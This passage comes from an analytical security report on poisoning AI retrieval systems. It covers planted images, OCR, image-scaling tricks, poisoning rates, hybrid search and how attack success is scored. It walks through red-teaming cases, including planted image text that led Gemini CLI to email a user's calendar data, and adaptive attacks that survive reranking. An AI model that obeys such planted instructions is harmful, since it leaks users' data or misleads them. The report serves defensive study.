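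Nova requires the customer to set up storage for copies of the images. The copies remain available even if someone changes or deletes the originals, according to AWS's *Prerequisites for multimodal knowledge bases*, which covers its European cloud. Without this storage, Data Automation reads only text.

Bedrock blocks some routes for planting images because it accepts them only from AWS's S3 file storage or from a source that the developer connects with custom code. AWS still listed this restriction in September 2026. A knowledge base that uses AWS's ready-made web crawler should therefore take in the text of an attacker's page but not its images. JPEG and PNG files can be up to 3.75 MB, and other documents up to 50 MB.

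OpenAI is the most restrictive. Its *File search* page listed no image formats among the accepted files in April 2026, and a developer in the forum thread *Upload and Attach Images to Vector Store* got an error when trying to add a PNG. In August 2026, *Assistants File Search* still listed reading images inside documents as a missing feature, but that page covers an older programming interface that OpenAI scheduled to shut down that month. The documentation for the replacement doesn't mention the limitation or its removal.

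*Assistants API with file search prompt input*, a developer's report, fits the older description. The developer found that a PDF made up only of images failed to load, while one with text and images produced answers based on the text. Many scanners add a hidden layer of recognised text to their PDFs. OpenAI's system would presumably index that layer, so a forged scan could still affect answers through its text.

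| Product | Documentation from | Standalone image | Image inside a document | Size limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | May–August 2026 | Not among the indexed file types | Used in answers, by an unstated method | 512 MB for Word, PowerPoint and PDF files |
| SharePoint OCR | October 2025 | Words extracted | Words extracted | |
| Azure AI Search | November 2024–August 2026 | Ignored by default; OCR, captions or embeddings optional | Same options, but Word and PDF results may differ | Maximum image width of 50–10,000 pixels, set by the customer |
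| Google File Search | September 2026 | Embedded and kept if the developer chooses the multimodal model | Not stated | 100 MB per file; images up to 4K by 4K pixels |
| Bedrock Knowledge Bases | November 2025–September 2026 | Converted to text or embedded, depending on the set-up | Depends on the parser | 50 MB per document; 3.75 MB for JPEG and PNG |
| OpenAI file search | April–August 2026 | Rejected | Not read, according to the older documentation | 512 MB |

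### What survives OCR, captioning and embedding

Ignoring images stops all three kinds of planted image, as long as the attacker can't put the same content in text. It also stops the assistant from reading genuine diagrams. This option would be impractical for the heating company because its manuals are scans.

OCR turns a readable instruction in an image into ordinary text. One model that Liu and colleagues tested was more likely to follow the instruction as text, but text-only filters can also inspect it in that form. OCR preserves a false pressure reading but drops false details that are drawn rather than written, such as the valve appearing on the wrong pipe. Computed pixel changes don't affect the text index as long as OCR reads the words correctly. They can still affect the answer if the system keeps the original picture and passes it to the model, as an application built on Azure can.

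Captioning is less predictable because the captioning model might quote an instruction in an image, summarise it or leave it out. In tests by Liang and colleagues, captions often left out the false detail in an image. This protects the user only if the answering model doesn't also receive the image.

An altered image can affect an index even if the index stores only the image's caption. If a captioning model mistook an acne drug for a prenatal supplement, as models did in the test by Zhang and colleagues, it would write a false description, and the index would store it like any other text. The test didn't include a retrieval index, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

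Direct embedding leaves an attacker the most to work with, because the picture itself determines the ranking. The main obstacle in the experiments by Shereen and colleagues was uncertainty about the embedding model, and the documentation removes some of it. File Search offers only one model that can embed images, so an attacker who knows that a company searches pictures with File Search knows which model it uses. But Google doesn't publish that model's internals, which the most successful attacks in those experiments required.

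An attacker might not need access to the embedding model's internals, because a vendor that sells access to its model lets customers make the similarity measurements that the black-box attack by Yang and colleagues needed. It is unclear whether the method would work on Google's or Amazon's model, and the attacker would still need to get the altered image into the collection.

### Resizing and compression

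Shrinking an image weakens small pixel changes by averaging them. If a system reduces the width and height by a factor of $s$ with simple averaging, each new pixel combines $s^2$ old ones. When the attacker has changed those old pixels by $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_{s^2}$, the new pixel changes by

$$\delta' = \frac{1}{s^2}\sum_{i=1}^{s^2} \delta_i$$

If each original pixel became 8 brightness steps lighter or darker at random, shrinking the image by a factor of $s$ per side would leave a typical change of $8/s$ steps. For Azure's example image, which shrinks by a factor of ten, that is 0.8 steps, and rounding to whole steps would erase many of the changes. But an attacker's computed changes aren't random, and averaging preserves their full size where neighbouring pixels all change in the same direction.

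JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, separates each block into coarse and fine patterns, and generally stores the fine patterns less precisely. Small pixel changes often depend on those fine patterns, so converting a PNG to JPEG can disturb an attack even if the image stays the same size. PNG files preserve every pixel exactly. Azure's example both shrinks images and converts them to JPEG.

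Neither process has much effect on a false pressure reading or a written instruction until the text becomes too small or blurred to read. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 2,480 pixels wide. If it were reduced to a maximum width of 1,000 pixels, large print would remain legible, but the smallest labels on a diagram might not, whether genuine or planted.

Embedding models also resize images, and the most common versions of CLIP shrink them to 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who computes changes to an image for CLIP has already accounted for that resizing, so only the product's additional processing is likely to interfere with the changes.

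Measurements from vision-language models support the general point but don't cover these products. Seip and Hein found that JPEG compression and blurring made their altered product photos less effective, but they tested which product an agent chose from a page. A retrieval attack might be more or less sensitive to the same processing.

The vendors leave out much of what is needed to apply these results. Google and AWS give maximum sizes but don't say whether they shrink or recompress images below the limits. Microsoft describes how Azure normalises images but not how Copilot processes them. A company could repeat the part-number test suggested for email, this time putting the pictures in a Word file and a PDF. This would show only whether words in pictures reach the answer, not whether small pixel changes do.

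### Pictures that change when they shrink

Shrinking an image can also help an attacker, as in the image-scaling attack by Trail of Bits. Each pixel in the smaller image is calculated from a group of original pixels, and some methods give certain original pixels much more weight than others. An attacker can design a picture so that those pixels form words once the system shrinks it.

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the instructions in the picture caused the assistant to email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker. By default, the tool connecting Gemini to the calendar approved every action automatically, so nobody had to confirm the email. The attack also worked on Google Assistant on an Android phone and on Genspark, another AI assistant. Vertex AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers, showed the user the full-size picture while the model received a smaller version. Trail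 of Bits gives no success rates.

Software packages shrink images in different ways, so Trail of Bits had to test each product to work out its method. An attacker outside the heating company couldn't easily test its private assistant. But if the company uses a commercial service, the attacker can buy access to the same service and test that, although the company's image size settings might differ.

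These demonstrations didn't involve retrieval, which would give attackers another chance to hide the instruction. A colleague who checked the file in the manuals folder would see only the full-size image, but if the system shrank it before running OCR, the hidden instruction could enter the index as searchable text.

Trail of Bits advises developers to avoid shrinking images and to limit the dimensions of uploads instead. Azure's customers can't turn off normalisation, but they could reject any image larger than their chosen maximum, so the service would have nothing to shrink. The answering model might still shrink the image later. If shrinking is unavoidable, Trail of Bits recommends showing users the version the model receives. In a retrieval system, that preview would be more useful to the person who approves files for the index than to the employee asking the question, who may never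 see the image.

Its strongest recommendation is to require the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. That would have given the user a chance to stop the calendar theft. Confirmation wouldn't help a technician who receives a false pressure reading, because the assistant takes no action beyond answering the question.

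## Poisoning rates in published attacks compared with corpus size

Once the forged boiler page is in the index, it has to outrank other pages before it can affect an answer. Researchers often use the poisoning rate to show how little an attacker needs to plant. With $m$ planted items and $n$ genuine ones, the rate is

$$\rho = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

Some published poisoning rates are as low as 0.001 percent, but a low rate may only mean that the researchers chose a large benchmark. It does not necessarily show that a few files could corrupt an enormous collection, and it is a poor guide to how much competition the planted item faced.

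### Rates in published experiments

The best-known result is for a text attack, *PoisonedRAG*, which reported 90 percent success with five planted texts per question in a database of millions of texts. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using 100 questions on Natural Questions, a benchmark with 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. In *ToxicRAG*, published in September, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one text per question in much smaller collections.

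The table sets these beside the main image attacks. A rate per question counts only the items planted for that question.

| Attack | Genuine items | Planted items | Poisoning rate | Top-k | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shereen and colleagues, universal page | 1,000 pages | 1 for all questions | 0.1% | 1 | Retriever, answering model and 80% of the questions |
| Liang and colleagues | 30,000 photographs | 1 per question, tested separately | 0.003% | 1 | The question and a picture that answers it |
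| *Poisoned-MRAG* | 481,782 image-text pairs | 5 per question, 250 in total | 0.001% per question, 0.05% in total | 3 | The question and the user's picture; also the retriever in the clean-label variant |
| Ha and colleagues, targeted | | 1 per question | | 1 or 2 | The question; in some tests, also the retriever |
| Yang and colleagues | More than 4,000 X-ray records | 40 in total | Under 1% | 1 | A sample of the archive and the encoder's similarity scores, but not the questions |
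| *PoisonedRAG*, repeated by Zhang and colleagues | 2,681,468 texts | 5 per question, 500 in total | 0.0002% per question, 0.02% in total | 5 | The question |
| Lu and colleagues, Natural Questions | 115–127 texts | 1 per question, 100 in total | 44–47% in total | 5 | The question |
| Lu and colleagues, HotpotQA | 200 texts | 1 per question, 100 in total | 33% in total | 5 | The question |
| Lu and colleagues, MS-MARCO | 9,139 texts | 1 per question, 100 in total | 1.1% in total | 5 | The question |

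Shereen and colleagues planted a single image for every question, while *Poisoned-MRAG* planted five pairs for each. The first attack's poisoning rate is still about 100 times as high, because its benchmark is much smaller.

The poisoning rate also depends on how the planted items are counted. The 0.001 percent for *Poisoned-MRAG* covers one question, but the paper defines the poisoned corpus as containing the pairs for all 50 questions, which raises the rate to about 0.05 percent. Liang and colleagues appear to have tested each edited photograph in its own copy of the corpus, since their notation gives every question a separate corpus. If they had added all 1,260 photographs at once, the photographs would have made up 4 percent of the largest corpus and more than half of the smallest.

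The poisoning rate is more informative when the attacker doesn't know the questions, as in the attack on medical archives by Yang and colleagues, because a planted X-ray then has to compete with much of the archive. If planted records made up 8 percent of the archive and were no closer to clinicians' images than genuine ones, at least one would appear in the top five for only about a third of questions. The attack's near-perfect retrieval at that rate was therefore due far more to the altered pixels than to the number of planted records.

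### One document per question, a hundred in the corpus

Lu and colleagues describe an attack that uses one document per target. Each document presents the false answer as a recent correction to an older answer. The attacker knows the question but nothing about the victim's retriever or answering model.

The experiments used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, and all 100 planted documents went into one shared index. The full benchmarks contain between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, but the main tests kept only the genuine texts associated with the chosen questions. On Natural Questions, this left at most 127 genuine texts beside 100 planted ones. Lu and colleagues disclose this and warn against treating the results as retrieval from millions of documents.

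With so few genuine texts, the retrieval figures are hard to interpret. On Natural Questions, the system retrieved a planted document for every question, but this measure also counts documents written for other questions. Planted documents held 47 percent of the places in the top five, or about 2.35 places per question. Only one of the 100 planted documents was written for each question, so on average at least 1.35 of those places went to documents written for other questions.

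The success rates are harder to inflate in this way, because a false document about a film wouldn't usually produce the attacker's answer to a question about a river. Depending on the answering model, they ranged from 86 to 91 percent on Natural Questions, 74 to 80 percent on HotpotQA, and 61 to 63 percent on MS-MARCO. MS-MARCO had about 91 genuine texts per question, compared with one or two in the others, so the planted document probably competed with more texts on the same subject. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, and each result comes from a single run.

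In a separate test, Lu and colleagues enlarged the HotpotQA corpus in steps from 1,000 to 100,000 genuine texts. Their attack's success varied less than that of an older single-document attack. But the added texts were a random sample of the benchmark, so few would have been about the target questions.

The number of planted documents also affects how much access an attacker needs. Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker can add one document for each question but can't change existing ones. They note that whether "a particular deployment grants such write access is outside the scope of the evaluation". An attacker who wants one false answer about a relief valve needs to add only one document, while repeating the experiment on Wikipedia would require getting 100 false claims past its editors.

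### Competition from relevant items

A forged page about a relief valve competes with the genuine page and perhaps a service bulletin about the same valve. The company's 50,000 invoices hardly matter, because the retriever ranks them far below all three. A more useful measure would therefore count only the items relevant to question $q$:

$$\rho_q = \frac{m_q}{m_q + r_q}$$

Here $m_q$ is the number of items planted for the question and $r_q$ is the number of genuine items that help answer it.

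Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two measures. They attacked the original Natural Questions corpus, a version with five correct texts added for each of the 100 target questions, and a version with 30 added for each. The larger addition came to only 3,000 texts in a corpus of 2.7 million. The table shows the results for the black-box version of *PoisonedRAG*, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model.

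| Correct texts added per question | Poisoning rate | Planted share of relevant texts | Top-five places held by planted texts | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019% | About 83% (5 of 6) | 96% | 62% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.019% | About 45% (5 of 11) | 48% | 11% | 65% |
| 30 | 0.019% | About 14% (5 of 36) | 19% | 3% | 89% |

The poisoning rate stayed the same to three decimal places while the attack's success rate fell from 62 to 3 percent. The planted share of relevant texts predicted the result much better. The estimate of that share assumes one correct text per question in the original corpus, because Zhang and colleagues found that most questions retrieved only one. It also assumes five planted texts per question, which fits the perfect retrieval scores in their tests on HotpotQA.

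The added texts were unusually well suited to countering the attack. GPT-4o-mini wrote them to support the correct answer, and each began with the target question, a technique the attack also uses to rank highly. Five ordinary manual pages that mention the right pressure would probably protect the answer less well.

Retrieving more texts didn't give the same protection. On the original corpus, most of the attacks Zhang and colleagues tested stayed highly effective when the system passed 30 texts to the model instead of five. Correct texts were scarce, so most of the extra ones were irrelevant and did little to counter the planted ones.

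The largest image test, in *Poisoned-MRAG*, did include relevant pairs that competed with the planted ones. Without an attack, the system always retrieved a relevant pair among its top three results on InfoSeek, and the answering models averaged 94 percent accuracy. Planting five dirty-label pairs for each question cut accuracy to 2 percent. The planted pairs made up only 0.001 percent of the corpus, but if each question had a single correct pair, they outnumbered the relevant pairs about five to one.

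### Different results at the same rate

The same number of planted items can succeed at different rates depending on how they are made. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o-mini to write the false texts, success on Natural Questions rose from 62 to 84 percent. *Poisoned-MRAG* compared attacks that started from the same images and texts. On InfoSeek, the system retrieved the dirty-label pairs every time, pairs with only their pixels optimised 19 percent of the time, and pairs made by adapting *PoisonedRAG* 5 percent of the time.

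*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that *PoisonedRAG* works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved, but later results suggest that this condition is too strict. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted one text per question, which can't outnumber even one correct text, and passed five texts to the model. With GPT-5.5, the *PoisonedRAG* method succeeded for 46 percent of questions on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 30 percent on MS-MARCO. The system may have retrieved no correct text for some of those questions, but the researchers had kept only questions that it answered correctly before the attack.

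Under the same conditions, an attack that presents the correct answer as out of date succeeded for 76, 91 and 69 percent of questions on the three benchmarks. All these figures may be somewhat high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any reply containing the false answer, including any that mentioned it only to reject it.

Planting more copies doesn't necessarily help an attacker if a filter can recognise them. PoisonedEye, an attack that Chenyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, plants images paired with text that contains an instruction. Liang and colleagues ran samples of it through the text check they used on captions, which blocked all of them. Planting 100 such pairs in a system with that check would probably work no better than planting one.

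### Why retrieval fell slowly with edited photographs

Liang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how corpus size affects planted images, because they ran the same attack against corpora of 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 photographs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the captions, the edited picture ranked first in the COCO collection for 92.8 percent of questions at 1,000 photographs, 85.2 percent at 10,000 and 79.8 percent at 30,000.

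This is a much slower fall than a simple model would predict. Suppose every photograph has the same small chance $p$ of outranking the planted one, whatever the question. The planted picture ranks first only if none of the $n$ photographs beats it:

$$R(n) = (1-p)^n$$

A result of 92.8 percent with 1,000 photographs implies that $p$ is about 1 in 13,400. Ten times as many photographs would give $0.928^{10}$, or about 47 percent, and 30 times as many would give $0.928^{30}$, or about 11 percent. The next table compares these predictions with the measurements and includes Llama 4 Scout, the captioning model with the lowest retrieval rates.

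| Photographs | Claude Sonnet 4.6, measured | Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted | Llama 4 Scout, measured | Llama 4 Scout, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.8% | Starting point | 81.1% | Starting point |
| 10,000 | 85.2% | 47% | 65.1% | 12% |
| 30,000 | 79.8% | 11% | 57.2% | 0.2% |

The model fails because the chance of being outranked depends on the question. One question in the dataset asks about the stars on an 1849 coin. Very few of COCO's everyday photographs are likely to match that question better than an edited picture of the coin. A question about a street or a common animal has many more potential rivals. If $p_q$ is the chance for question $q$, the average over all questions in the set $Q$ is

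$$R(n) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} (1-p_q)^n$$

In an invented example, no photograph can outrank the planted picture for 90 of 100 questions, while each photograph has a 1 in 1,000 chance of outranking it for the other ten. With 1,000 photographs, the planted picture ranks first for 93.7 percent of questions on average. With 10,000, it loses nearly all of those ten questions but none of the others, so the figure falls to 90 percent. Extrapolating from the 93.7 percent figure, assuming the same chance for every question, would have predicted 52 percent.

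The content of the photographs also affects how well the attack works. With the same captioning model, the same poisoning rate and 30,000 photographs in each corpus, the planted picture ranked first for 88 percent of questions in Flickr30k and 79.8 percent in COCO.

### Whether the original pictures were in the corpus

The edited pictures came from WebQA photographs. Liang and colleagues describe adding the edited versions to COCO and Flickr30k but do not mention adding the originals. They tested the originals only by giving them directly to the answering model.

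The results also suggest that the original photographs were missing from the corpus. An edited photograph and its original usually have very similar captions, and the question rarely favours the altered detail, so if both were in the corpus, each should rank first about half the time. The edited photograph ranked first for 92.8 percent of questions in COCO and 97.9 percent in Flickr30k, which would be very unlikely if the original were present. It was therefore ranked almost entirely against unrelated photographs. The published code could be used to check whether the originals were included.

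Adding the original could matter more than adding 29,000 unrelated photographs. If the original and the planted picture were equally likely to rank first, the 79.8 percent rate at the largest corpus size would fall to about 40 percent. With $r$ equally good genuine pictures, the planted picture would rank first about one time in $r+1$, before counting any losses to unrelated photographs.

This is why the series can't be extended to millions of images. If each tripling of the corpus beyond 30,000 photographs lowered the rate by 5.4 percentage points, as the last one did, the planted picture would still rank first for about 57 percent of questions in a collection of 3 million. But the fall was already getting steeper, since the earlier tenfold increase lowered the rate by only 7.6 points, and three measurements aren't enough to predict what happens next. A real collection of 3 million pictures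 would also differ in content from a larger sample of everyday photographs, and might include the original, other views of the same coin and copies of both.

### Sizes of real collections

The web collections described earlier are far larger than any corpus used in the image tests. Wikimedia Commons has more than 150 million media files, about 5,000 times as many as the largest corpus that Liang and colleagues used and 300 times as many as the one in *Poisoned-MRAG*. LAION-2B-en lists 2.3 billion images. Among the text benchmarks, MS-MARCO comes closest to a web collection, with 8.8 million passages gathered from web pages through Microsoft's Bing.

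A larger collection protects some subjects much better than others. Commons probably has thousands of photographs of a famous bridge, so a doctored one would compete with many others, but it may have only one photograph of a discontinued boiler, or none. A planted picture of that boiler could therefore face less competition in a collection of 150 million files than a planted picture of the bridge would in a collection of 30,000.

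Attackers can also reach a high poisoning rate without gaining much influence over any particular answer. The expired domains that Carlini and colleagues priced at $60 a year would have given an attacker control of 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M, ten times the rate per question in *Poisoned-MRAG*. But few of those images would have captions that match a question about one relief valve.

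Shared drives and product catalogues are harder to place on this scale. Companies rarely publish how many files their assistants search, and readers can't infer how many photographs a marketplace indexes from its number of listings. The 1,000-page collection that Shereen and colleagues used could well be about the size of the heating company's manuals folder. Large companies and marketplaces must have far more items, but a search may cover only part of them.

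Permission filtering shows that the total number of files may matter little. For the new employee who can open only 500 of a company's 50,000 files, one planted file makes up 0.2 percent of the files searched instead of 0.002 percent. That hundredfold increase hardly affects the attack if the genuine boiler page is among those 500 files, because the forged page still competes mainly with the genuine one. If the employee can't open the genuine page, the forged one may have no competition.

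A company can estimate its exposure by listing the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm and counting the pages that answer each one. Its shared drive may have only one page that gives a relief valve's opening pressure, for example.

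## Whether laboratory success rates carry over to deployed systems

Most published success rates come from systems simpler than the ones companies run. The heating company's assistant might split its manuals into short passages, search them by keyword as well as by embedding, and rerank the results. Many experiments skip all of these steps. When researchers add them to tests of text attacks, older attacks usually succeed much less often, but redesigned attacks recover most of the loss.

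### Splitting and reranking

Nie and colleagues measured how splitting documents into passages and reranking the results change the final answers. They tested three published attacks and their own, CRCP, with six answering models on three question-answering benchmarks. The simple system passed the retriever's results straight to the answering model. The fuller system used split documents and reranked the results before passing them on. The table gives the share of questions for which the attacker's answer appeared, as a range over models and benchmarks.

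| Attack | Retrieval only | With splitting and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

The older attacks did little harm in the fuller system. With PoisonedRAG, for example, Qwen3-Max answered 58 percent of Natural Questions correctly, the same as with no attack. CRCP, which Nie and colleagues designed to withstand both steps, lost almost none of its effectiveness. It succeeded for 65 to 86 percent of questions against four published defences.

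In CRCP's main tests, the attacker could use open models of the same type as the victim's to refine the documents, an advantage that an outsider may lack. It is also unclear what makes the attack so robust. The paper attributes this to its optimisation against the reranker, without which success fell from 92 to 56 percent. But success fell further, to 43 percent, without the part that keeps each passage coherent.

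A second study, *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern with a weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the victim's system and can't send it test questions. Hu and colleagues point out that earlier experiments often used documents too short to need splitting. Earlier attacks also relied on users asking the exact question the attacker expected, and slight rewording could halve their success. Confundo, a language model that Hu and colleagues trained to write more robust false passages, was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at changing factual answers. They warn that a company testing its assistant with the older attacks may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

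Reranking can also help an attacker. In the product search that Yin and colleagues studied, adding a reranker raised the success of seven attacks by an average of 16.5 percentage points, before the system cut the list from ten products to five. The rerankers that Nie and colleagues used only score how well a passage answers the question. Yin and colleagues used a general language model as the reranker, and persuasive text in a listing can influence it as well as the model that writes the answer.

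When Yin and colleagues also included the search, three attacks that add computed strings of text succeeded less than 2 percent of the time, even though the attacker had full access to the model that both reranked the results and answered. The attacks that remained effective lost about 14 points on average.

Splitting documents into passages shouldn't weaken most planted images, because a photograph normally goes into the index whole and its caption is short enough to fit in one passage. But if the company uses OCR to convert a scanned manual to text, the valve's name could end up in one passage and the false pressure in the next. The genuine page would have the same problem.

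The effect of reranking is harder to predict for images. Ha and colleagues found that reranking could help an attacker who supplied false captions, but the system that Liang and colleagues attacked with edited photographs had no reranker. A reranker that favours direct answers would probably rate a forged manual page about as highly as the genuine one.

Rewording the question should matter little for false evidence, since the forged page shows the wrong pressure however the technician asks. It could matter more for computed pixel changes, which target particular embeddings. Yang and colleagues tested something similar in their medical attack by drawing the clinicians' X-rays and the archive from different parts of each dataset. The attacker had to prepare for unseen images, but these came from the same dataset as the archive. A hospital with different scanners might be harder to attack.

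### Adding keyword search

Many search systems combine embeddings with keyword matching, an arrangement called hybrid retrieval. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested whether this protects against poisoned text. The system scores document $d$ for question $q$ as

$$S_{\text{hybrid}}(q,d) = \alpha\, \hat{v}(q,d) + (1-\alpha)\, \hat{b}(q,d)$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the embedding similarity and $\hat{b}$ is the score from BM25, a standard method of keyword matching. Both run from 0 to 1 for each question, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the embeddings.

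The attack plants two documents that must both reach the top five results. Thornton tried it 50 times on 67,941 posts from the question-and-answer site Security Stack Exchange. Both documents reached the top five in 38 percent of attempts with embeddings alone and in none with hybrid retrieval. The attacker's computed changes raised the embedding similarity but didn't add the words in the question. With only 50 attempts, a true success rate of up to about 6 percent could still produce no successes.

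The 38 percent is only a retrieval rate. Thornton counted an attack as fully successful only if the documents also stayed out of at least 70 percent of searches on harmless questions, where someone might notice them. 3 of the 50 attacks met both conditions. An adapted attack that targeted keywords as well as embeddings did far better.

| Attack | Search method | Both documents retrieved | Full success |
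|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Embeddings only | 38% | 6% |
| Original | Hybrid | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted | Hybrid | 100% | 20–44% |

Thornton's summary compares the original attack's 38 percent with the adapted attack's 20 to 44 percent, which makes hybrid retrieval look more protective than it was. On each measure, the adapted attack did better against hybrid retrieval than the original did against a system without it. This second comparison is somewhat unfair to hybrid retrieval, because Thornton ran the adapted attack on a sample of only 2,000 documents, where it had much less competition.

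Thornton recommends giving keywords at least half the weight. That setting stopped every original attack, but so did a lower weight. The adapted attack succeeded most often when keywords had the most weight, so a company that expects attackers to know about its keyword search might prefer the lower weight.

In a smaller test on 156,777 documents from a network security company, attack documents that Thornton had prepared for a different collection failed in all three scenarios. Those he prepared with the embedding model used in the test ranked first or second every time. Thornton searched his own copy of the company's documents and did not attack the company's assistant.

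Hybrid retrieval can protect an image collection only if the images have searchable text, such as captions or words from OCR. It should work fairly well against an off-topic page with computed pixel changes, because the page would contain few of the words in the question. It should do little against an edited photograph, whose caption is usually almost the same as the original's. Sellers who write their own product descriptions can include the words shoppers use. These are predictions based on how the methods work, and no one appears to have tested them with planted images.

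### What counts as a success

Scoring rules can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Many text studies, like the one by Zhurekbay and colleagues, count any reply that contains the attacker's answer as a success. If an attacker wanted a technician's assistant to answer 5 bar, that rule would count the reply "One page lists 5 bar, but the manual lists 3 bar" as a success.

Nie and colleagues reported that, in the simple system, PoisonedRAG's success rate with GPT-4o on Natural Questions was 88 percent, while GPT-4o's accuracy was 33 percent. These add up to 121 percent, so at least a fifth of the replies must have counted as both correct and successfully attacked.

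Dahal and Xiong (2026) examined the problem in *Prevented is Not Protected* by asking each question four times, with and without planted passages and with and without a defence. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of Llama-3-8B's undefended replies. It also appeared in 17 replies without planted passages, so the attack did not cause all 60.

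When GPT-4o-mini classified the same replies by meaning, it counted only 35 that endorsed the attacker's answer. Its verdicts on nine more were uncertain, so the true number could be higher. Its definite verdicts matched a human reviewer's in 64 of 69 cases.

The scoring method also changed which defences seemed to work. By text matching, a defence called TrustRAG prevented 20 successful attacks but introduced 20 new ones. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of replies and confirmed 16 of the prevented attacks but only 6 of the new ones. In the other 14 cases, the defended reply mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. By the judge's count, TrustRAG cut endorsements from 35 to 11. It may have done this partly by making answers vaguer, since the judge couldn't tell whether 147 of the 200 defended answers to ordinary questions were correct.

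A defence's results can also depend on how many items the researchers plant. When researchers planted one passage per question, two detectors that look for unusual patterns in retrieval scores caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks. With five passages per question, they caught none of 96, because the planted passages filled most of the results and no longer stood out. Even a single edited photograph might escape such a detector, since its score should be close to a genuine picture's.

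These scoring problems apply to images as much as to text, but affect some image studies more than others. Liang and colleagues had a model judge whether each reply meant the same as the attacker's answer, which avoids the problem of passing mentions. They also gave the six answering models the original pictures. The models answered 83.6 percent of the questions correctly, so at most about 16 percent of their replies could have matched the attacker's answer. With the edited pictures, 69.8 percent matched, so most of the effect must come from the edits.

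### Which attempts the success rate includes

The success rates that Liang and colleagues report leave out edited pictures that failed their quality check. They tried to make an edited picture for each of 6,046 questions, and 4,416 of the pictures passed. If every rejected picture counted as a failure, the measured success rate of 55.9 percent in the example from the beginning of this report would fall to about 41 percent.

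The higher figure is more useful for judging a real attack, because an attacker who discards a failed edit before publishing it wastes only a little computer time.

The choice of questions probably matters more. Liang and colleagues removed ambiguous questions and those that one screening model answered correctly and the other didn't. Their final test used equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and equal numbers of each type of edit. Technicians' questions won't have that mix. The attack could do better than average if most of their questions are about printed numbers the model doesn't know, and worse if most are about where a part sits on a diagram.

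The 55.9 percent also assumes that the picture is already in the index. If $w$ is the chance that an attacker gets the picture into a source and keeps it there until the system collects it, and $g$ is the chance that ingestion then leaves it searchable and readable, the overall chance is

$$P = w \times g \times 0.559$$

No study has measured $w$ and $g$ for planted images in a deployed system. The values below are invented for illustration.

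| Illustrative assumption | $w$ | $g$ | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, where both steps always succeed | 100% | 100% | 55.9% |
| High: an employee adds a picture to a folder that the assistant indexes | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Mixed: the same employee, but the system ignores most pictures | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Low: a stranger edits a public site, and the system ignores most pictures | 5% | 20% | 0.6% |

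The high result is about 80 times the low one, a far wider range than Liang and colleagues found between answering models or between captioning models. All four results would roughly halve if the collection also held a genuine picture that matched equally well. The test collections apparently held no such picture.

The calculation could also overestimate the attack's success if the pictures that get past review are less effective than average. Changes of colour and replaced objects misled the models most often in the tests, but a reviewer who knows the subject might spot them more easily than a small change of shape. The success rate for the remaining pictures could then be well below 55.9 percent.

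### Repeated and adapted attacks

Attackers don't have to stop after one failure. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At the low estimate of 0.6 percent per attempt, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 43 percent chance of at least one success. One success may be enough for data theft, because the attacker keeps whatever the assistant sends out, but misleading a particular technician requires the attack to succeed on the question that technician asks.

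But attempts against one system are rarely independent. Suppose the 20 percent for ingestion is the chance that the company's system reads such pictures at all. If it doesn't, all 100 attempts fail. The chance of at least one success is then about 19 percent, and further attempts cannot raise it above 20 percent. Repeated attempts also give moderators and administrators more chances to notice the attacker.

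Attackers can also learn from failure, which laboratory tests of a fixed attack don't measure. CRCP, Confundo and Thornton's adapted attack all regained much or all of the success that older methods lost in a more realistic system. But the researchers knew which obstacle they had to overcome, and an outsider who never sees the company's search results may not.

AI models could make such adaptation easier. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested models as attackers against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and found that more capable models were better attackers. It also suggests that a model's skill at prompt injection is linked to its skill in other areas of cybersecurity. Attacks may therefore improve as models get better at resisting them.

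Some experiments restrict the attacker more than a real system would. Liang and colleagues, for example, gave the attacker no control over text. EchoLeak and GeminiJack, the attacks on Microsoft's and Google's office assistants, also showed that finished products could retrieve outside content and that it could get past their safeguards. The two attacks are strong evidence that this route exists, but they used plain text, so they are weak evidence about images.

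### Current models and injected instructions

One large public test of injected instructions produced low success rates per attempt. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 competitors made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

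The success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, see the reply and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. The 8,648 successes make up 3.2 percent of all tries but 12.8 percent of submissions. Successes rose roughly in line with the number of tries and showed no sign of levelling off. Even against the most resistant model, an attacker with a constant 0.5 percent chance per try would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries.

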